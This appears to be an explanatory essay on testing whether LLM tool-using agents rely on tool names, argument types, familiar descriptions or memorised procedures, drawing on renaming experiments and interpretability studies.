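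## What an unchanged score shows

Suppose an agent scores about the same under the old names and several sets of aliases, and the whole interval for its renaming gap lies within a margin the tester set beforehand. The strongest valid conclusion is that, within that margin, the agent's success on these tasks did not depend on which of these names its tools had.

This conclusion is useful to a developer whose suppliers rename their tools, but it applies only to the kinds of alias tested. In Tajdini and colleagues' experiment, AgentLM kept nearly all of its shopping score with meaningless names but lost almost all of it with `find` and `press`. The conclusion is also limited to names. Renaming doesn't change the argument types, the order of the tool list, the descriptions, the wording of the request or the usual sequence of calls, and the agent could still be using a shortcut that depends on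 any of them.

### An agent that goes by argument types

One task pattern in AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's framework, uses only three tools. The agent fetches a list, passes each number in it to `tool_b` along with a fixed second number, and adds up the results. An agent could have memorised the order in which the kinds of argument appear, including the rule "the tool with two integer arguments comes second".

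| What the agent has memorised | Call under the old names | Call under the new names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integer comes first | `tool_a_list(seed=1)` | `enumerate_patients(intake_seed=1)` | [21, 28, 35] |
| Two integers come second, once for each item | `tool_b(i=21, j=2)` | `correlate_signals(channel_a=21, channel_b=2)` | 53 |
| | `tool_b(i=28, j=2)` | `correlate_signals(channel_a=28, channel_b=2)` | 67 |
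| | `tool_b(i=35, j=2)` | `correlate_signals(channel_a=35, channel_b=2)` | 81 |
| A list comes last | `tool_d(numbers=[53, 67, 81])` | `accumulate_readings(readings=[53, 67, 81])` | 201 |

The agent takes the numbers from the prompt and copies the names from the schemas, but it never uses a description. Shuffling the tool list does not affect it.

Let c* be everything the agent receives, with each name replaced by a numbered blank and the same number used wherever a name repeats. Renaming doesn't change c*, so an agent whose choices depend only on c* meets the exact standard of invariance from earlier and will pass every other renaming test of this task too. Testing it with more aliases or more tasks of the same kind would not help the tester.

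Adding an unused decoy tool that also takes two integers would work, because the agent would have no way to choose between it and `tool_b`. A task that needs the two-integer tool first would also work, because the agent would start with the list tool anyway.

Elkoussy and Perez's trained model could have learned something like this, because no other training tool takes the same arguments as `tool_b` or `tool_d`. But argument types can't explain everything it did, because it also solved some runs of the network task with two unfamiliar tools that each take a single number.

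### Familiar descriptions and familiar requests

An agent can also rely on memorised wording in a tool's description instead of its name. When Lv and colleagues renamed the adult ticket tool `Tool_r6t7`, its description still began "Calculate the discounted adult ticket price", and its arguments were still `name` and `mode`. An agent that had memorised the phrase "adult ticket price" in training would find the tool under any name. That is closer to understanding than memorising the name, but the agent could still fail if a supplier rewrote the documentation. Testers can check for this by rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning.

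Rewording the user's request also lowers accuracy, and here the usual ranking of the two training methods is reversed. Lv and colleagues rewrote the requests in two ways. One made them colloquial or indirect, so that a plain request for the distance between two points began "Spatially, what's the meter gap between". The other surrounded them with polite and irrelevant text. The agent trained by reinforcement learning kept 82% of its accuracy with the first change and 67% with the second, while the agent trained by imitation kept 95% and 91%.

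The reinforcement-learning agent had done much better with random identifiers. So an agent can be nearly unaffected by a tool's name and still lose a third of its accuracy when the user chats. The chatter was probably hard in itself, since the untrained model kept only 48%. But the trained agent lost 30 percentage points and the untrained one 15, so much of the gain from training depended on plainly worded requests.

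### Following, recalling and working out a procedure

When people say that an agent "learned the procedure", they may mean any of three abilities. The agent might be able to follow a procedure that the prompt spells out. It might be able to recall one from training when the prompt only hints at it, as when a manager asks it to process the monthly invoices "as usual". Or it might be able to work out a procedure that is new to it from a goal and a list of tools.

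AgentLTL's prompts test the ability to follow written instructions. In the full benchmark, the prompts have sections headed "PROCEDURE", "RULES" and "ANSWER FORMAT". An agent with no memory of any earlier task could get full marks by following the instructions, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B came close to doing so.

Recall may contribute to a trained model's score, but these prompts can't show how much. An agent that recognises a pattern after the first sentence and completes it from memory produces the same trace as one that reads to the end. A tester could tell them apart with a prompt that contradicts the training pattern, for example by reversing it to send even numbers to `tool_c` and odd ones to `tool_b`. An agent that relies on recall would follow the training pattern instead of the prompt. Leaving the steps out of the prompt would test recall alone.

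The prompts cannot test whether an agent can work out a procedure, because the right answer is whatever the written steps produce. They give no separate goal from which an agent could derive the steps. Elkoussy and Perez describe their results as "consistent with the model acquiring procedural structure". The simplest reading is that the model got better at following written procedures, including some it had not seen. That skill is valuable, but a firm that expects its agent to know how invoices work needs a different test.

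Lv and colleagues' requests are closer to such a test. A user gives a telephone number and asks where the place is, and the agent has to work out that it must look up the name first and then the coordinates. After thousands of training examples, though, the agent may remember that sequence, and only changing the sequence can show whether it can work out a new one.

### The same average, different tasks

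As with Singh's compressed models, an unchanged average can hide gains and losses on individual tasks. Elkoussy and Perez's trained model solved 24 of the 39 tasks with new names. Suppose it had also solved 24 of the same 39 with the old names. The renaming gap would be zero, but the two sets of solved tasks could share as few as 9 tasks (24 + 24 − 39). The model would then have solved 15 tasks only with the old names and another 15 only with the new ones.

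This could easily happen when some aliases are clearer than others. `aggregate_metrics` might help the agent complete tasks that end in a sum, while `verify_checksum` causes it to fail tasks that begin with `tool_a`. The average would mislead a developer who needs only one of these procedures. Separate scores for each procedure would reveal the problem, as they did with the nested-loop template.

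A score can also stay the same because the agent did not respond to the change. Lv and colleagues added tools that did in one call what had taken two, such as finding a place's location directly from its telephone number. The imitation agent kept at least 98% of its accuracy but hardly ever used the shortcuts. With the telephone shortcut available, it still made 2.88 calls per task, the same as before. The reinforcement-learning agent went from 2.68 calls to 2.49 and kept 96% of its accuracy, so accuracy alone makes the agent that hardly used the shortcuts look slightly more adaptable.

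In a renaming test this is a danger only if the environment still accepts the old names.

### A pass after training on many names

Several of the remedies described earlier train an agent on many sets of names. Passing a renaming test then shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence about what else the agent may rely on.

How much an unchanged score shows depends on whether any of the tested agents rely on names. Suppose that of 100 agents trained with fixed names, 40 rely on names, 30 rely on argument types or familiar sequences, and 30 follow the procedure. The 40 that rely on names fail a renaming test. Half of the 60 that pass follow the procedure, compared with 30% of all the agents tested, so passing is evidence that an agent follows the procedure. Now suppose that training with varied names has already prevented name shortcuts, and the 100 agents are split evenly between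 the other two groups. All of them pass, so the proportion that follows the procedure is still half, and passing provides no new evidence.

Training with varied names may still have improved more than the agent's handling of names, because an agent that can't rely on names is more likely to learn to use the descriptions. But varying the names doesn't discourage a shortcut based on argument types, which works equally well under every alias. A fair test of an agent trained this way has to change something that stayed fixed during training.

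### Changing the order, the rule and the field

Lv and colleagues ran three such tests on the two agents from their comparison of training methods. The table gives the percentage of the 880 tasks that each model solved, with the share of its original accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation, 800 steps | Reinforcement learning, 280 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
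| Adult ticket factor changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0 (95%) | 68.9 (84%) | 92.3 (101%) |
| Child ticket factor changes from 0.2 to 0.1 | 30.5 (104%) | 76.5 (93%) | 92.6 (101%) |
| Same structure in a medical setting | 26.8 (91%) | 59.2 (72%) | 87.8 (96%) |
| Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 20.2 (69%) | 39.7 (48%) | 43.6 (48%) |

The ticket tools return a discounted price, so when the user asks for the original price, the agent has to divide by the factor in the description. The reinforcement-learning agent did just as well when the factor changed, but the imitation agent lost 13 points on the adult ticket test. Only about a third of the requests in the dataset concern prices, so its accuracy on those must have fallen by about 40 points.

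In one failure, the tool returned 18.8 and the agent wrote that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0, when the right answer is 188. Lv and colleagues say the agent still used the old factor of 0.5, but dividing by 0.5 gives 37.6. Dividing by 0.2, the old factor for children's tickets, gives 94. Whichever factor it used, the agent quoted the new rule and then gave an answer that did not follow from it.

The medical test is the closest to a renaming, although it sounds like the most drastic change. `search_map_coordinates` becomes `get_medical_facility_coords`, and the tool for child ticket prices becomes `get_vaccine_cost_by_name`. All twelve tools get new names and the requests mention medical places, but each tool does the same job as before. In the published example, even the invented place name and its coordinates are unchanged. The reinforcement-learning agent's 96% is therefore good evidence that it doesn't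 need the old names, but only weakly supports the idea that it could handle real hospital tasks.

Reversing the order lowered accuracy the most. In training, an agent could get coordinates from a name, a telephone number from coordinates, and a name from a telephone number, but could not go directly the other way. The test reversed all three lookups. Finding the name for a telephone number had taken one tool call, but now the agent had to get the coordinates first. Both trained agents lost more than half of their accuracy. Lv and colleagues report that both often acted as though the old order still held, even though the descriptions gave the new one.

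The reversed tools also had new names, because `caller_id_lookup` no longer described a tool that finds numbers. The new names alone can't explain the reinforcement-learning agent's loss, because it lost only 4% in the medical test, where every name was new. They may explain a good part of the imitation agent's loss, since it lost 28% in that test.

The untrained model also lost nearly a third of its accuracy, so the reversed task may be harder for any model. Subtracting the untrained model's score leaves the gain from training, which falls from 53 points to 19 for imitation and from 62 to 23 for reinforcement learning. Each agent therefore kept a little over a third of its gain, but this similarity depends on when the imitation agent is tested. After 600 training steps it solved only 15% of the reversed tasks, fewer than the untrained model, and by step 800 it solved 40%. The reinforcement-learning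 agent stayed between 43% and 45% from step 160 onwards.

Training on renamed tools and reworded descriptions seems to help here as well. Lv and colleagues report that it reduced the imitation agent's loss on the reversed order from 28.0% to 10.6%. But in their detailed results, the loss without this training is 52%, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Some of the benefit may also come from the new names in the test rather than the new order.

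### Crossing names with procedures

A better design would vary names and procedures independently. It needs four sets of tasks, one for each combination of old or new names with old or new procedures, and scores from the same model before and after training. The table shows what different patterns in the gain from training would suggest.

| Old names, old procedures | New names, old procedures | Old names, new procedures | New names, new procedures | Likely explanation |
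|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Small | Small | The agent memorised particular traces, names included |
| Large | Large | Small | Small | It learned particular procedures, or a shortcut such as argument types |
| Large | Small | Large | Small | It can handle new procedures, but only with tools it knows by name |
| Large | Large | Large | Small | It can cope with either change but not both, perhaps because familiar names help it follow an unfamiliar procedure |
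| Large | Small | Large | Large | A familiar procedure brings back the old names, which a count of legacy calls could confirm |
| Large | Large | Large | Large | It has a general skill that depends on neither |

An ordinary renaming test gives results for only the first two columns, so it can't distinguish the second, fourth and last rows. Even the last row applies only to the new procedures tested. If the two-integer tool comes second in all of them, the agent that relies on argument types will pass again.

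Elkoussy and Perez already have three of the four combinations. Training added 63 points with old names and old patterns, and 38 points when either the names or the patterns were new. Nobody has combined their unseen patterns with their aliases, though the generator could do it with little extra work. If the two losses of about 24 points simply added up, the gain in the missing combination would be about 14 points. A gain close to 38 would mean that the second change does no further harm once the first has been made. That would suggest that part of the original gain came from memorised traces, which any change breaks, and the rest from a more general skill. (The earlier doubts about whether these tests contain comparable tasks apply here too.)

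The new procedures should use the old tools in new combinations. If the tools change direction, as in the reversed test, their old names become misleading, so pairing the old names with new procedures is no longer a fair test. The old and new procedures should also require similar numbers of calls and be about equally hard for the untrained model.

The main difficulty is that the test needs many tasks. To learn whether new names have a larger effect on new procedures than on old ones, a tester has to combine eight scores. With a separate sample of 100 tasks for each score, the margin of error is up to 28 points. Using the same tasks under both sets of names narrows the margin, but old and new procedures can't be paired this way.

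### Looking inside the model

All these tests infer what an agent relies on from its behavior. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might show this more directly. For renaming, the ideal finding would be that the agent represents "the tool for odd numbers" the same way whether the tool is called `tool_c` or `normalize_reading`.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something similar in a much simpler task. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made of arbitrary words, such as "cup road cup" and "pen lion pen", and had it complete a third, such as "hat moon". The answer is "hat", because the first word repeats. In the other version, the second word repeats, so the answer would be "moon". The model was right 95% of the time. The words were random, so it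 could not have learned which ones go together.

The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers convert each word into its role in the pattern, such as "first item". Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers look up the word that currently has that role. A model that treated tools this way could carry out a procedure whatever the tools were called.

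To test the account, Yang and colleagues ran the model on two prompts in which the same word had different roles. They then copied the output of selected heads from one run into the other, and the model's preference shifted towards the answer that fitted the copied role. When they switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

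The heads that represent roles also kept some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about it. This leftover information could also help explain why new names can lower an agent's score even when the agent has a fairly abstract grasp of the task. However, their experiments involved no tools.

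A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved it with simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' database agent relied more on old names and then a little less as training went on, although nobody has shown that the two patterns have the same cause.

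Interpretability research on tool-using agents has begun but does not yet answer the question. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that use of these methods on agents is still limited, and finds that realistic agent tasks can violate the methods' assumptions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that researchers can add to make a model call a tool, or subtract to stop it, but this concerns only whether the model calls a tool at all.

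The study closest to the question of procedures is Sun and Kazakov's (2026) *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and recorded its internal activity. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on that activity to predict, for each pair of tool calls, whether the earlier call's result supplied an argument to the later call. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a real link above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

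| Information available to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| The model's internal activity | 0.869 |

The model's internal activity contains information about how data flows between calls, beyond what names and positions provide. But names and positions alone predict this flow almost as well, so one can guess much of a procedure from the surface of a trace. The probe did better on indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, scoring 0.986 compared with 0.823 for position alone.

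Information inside a model doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. When Sun and Kazakov copied activity from one run into another, the probe's reading of a later step shifted slightly, but the agent's next call never changed. They also didn't rename the tools, so the probe may respond to something tied to the tool names.

A natural next step would be to combine their method with a renaming test. A researcher could train the probe on traces with old names and apply it to traces with aliases. A more informative experiment would copy the activity that represents a tool's role from a run with old names into a run with new ones. If the agent then wrote the new name for that role, it would have linked the name to the role rather than memorised a string. The tool list should include a second tool with the same argument types, because otherwise the "role" might only mean "takes two integers".
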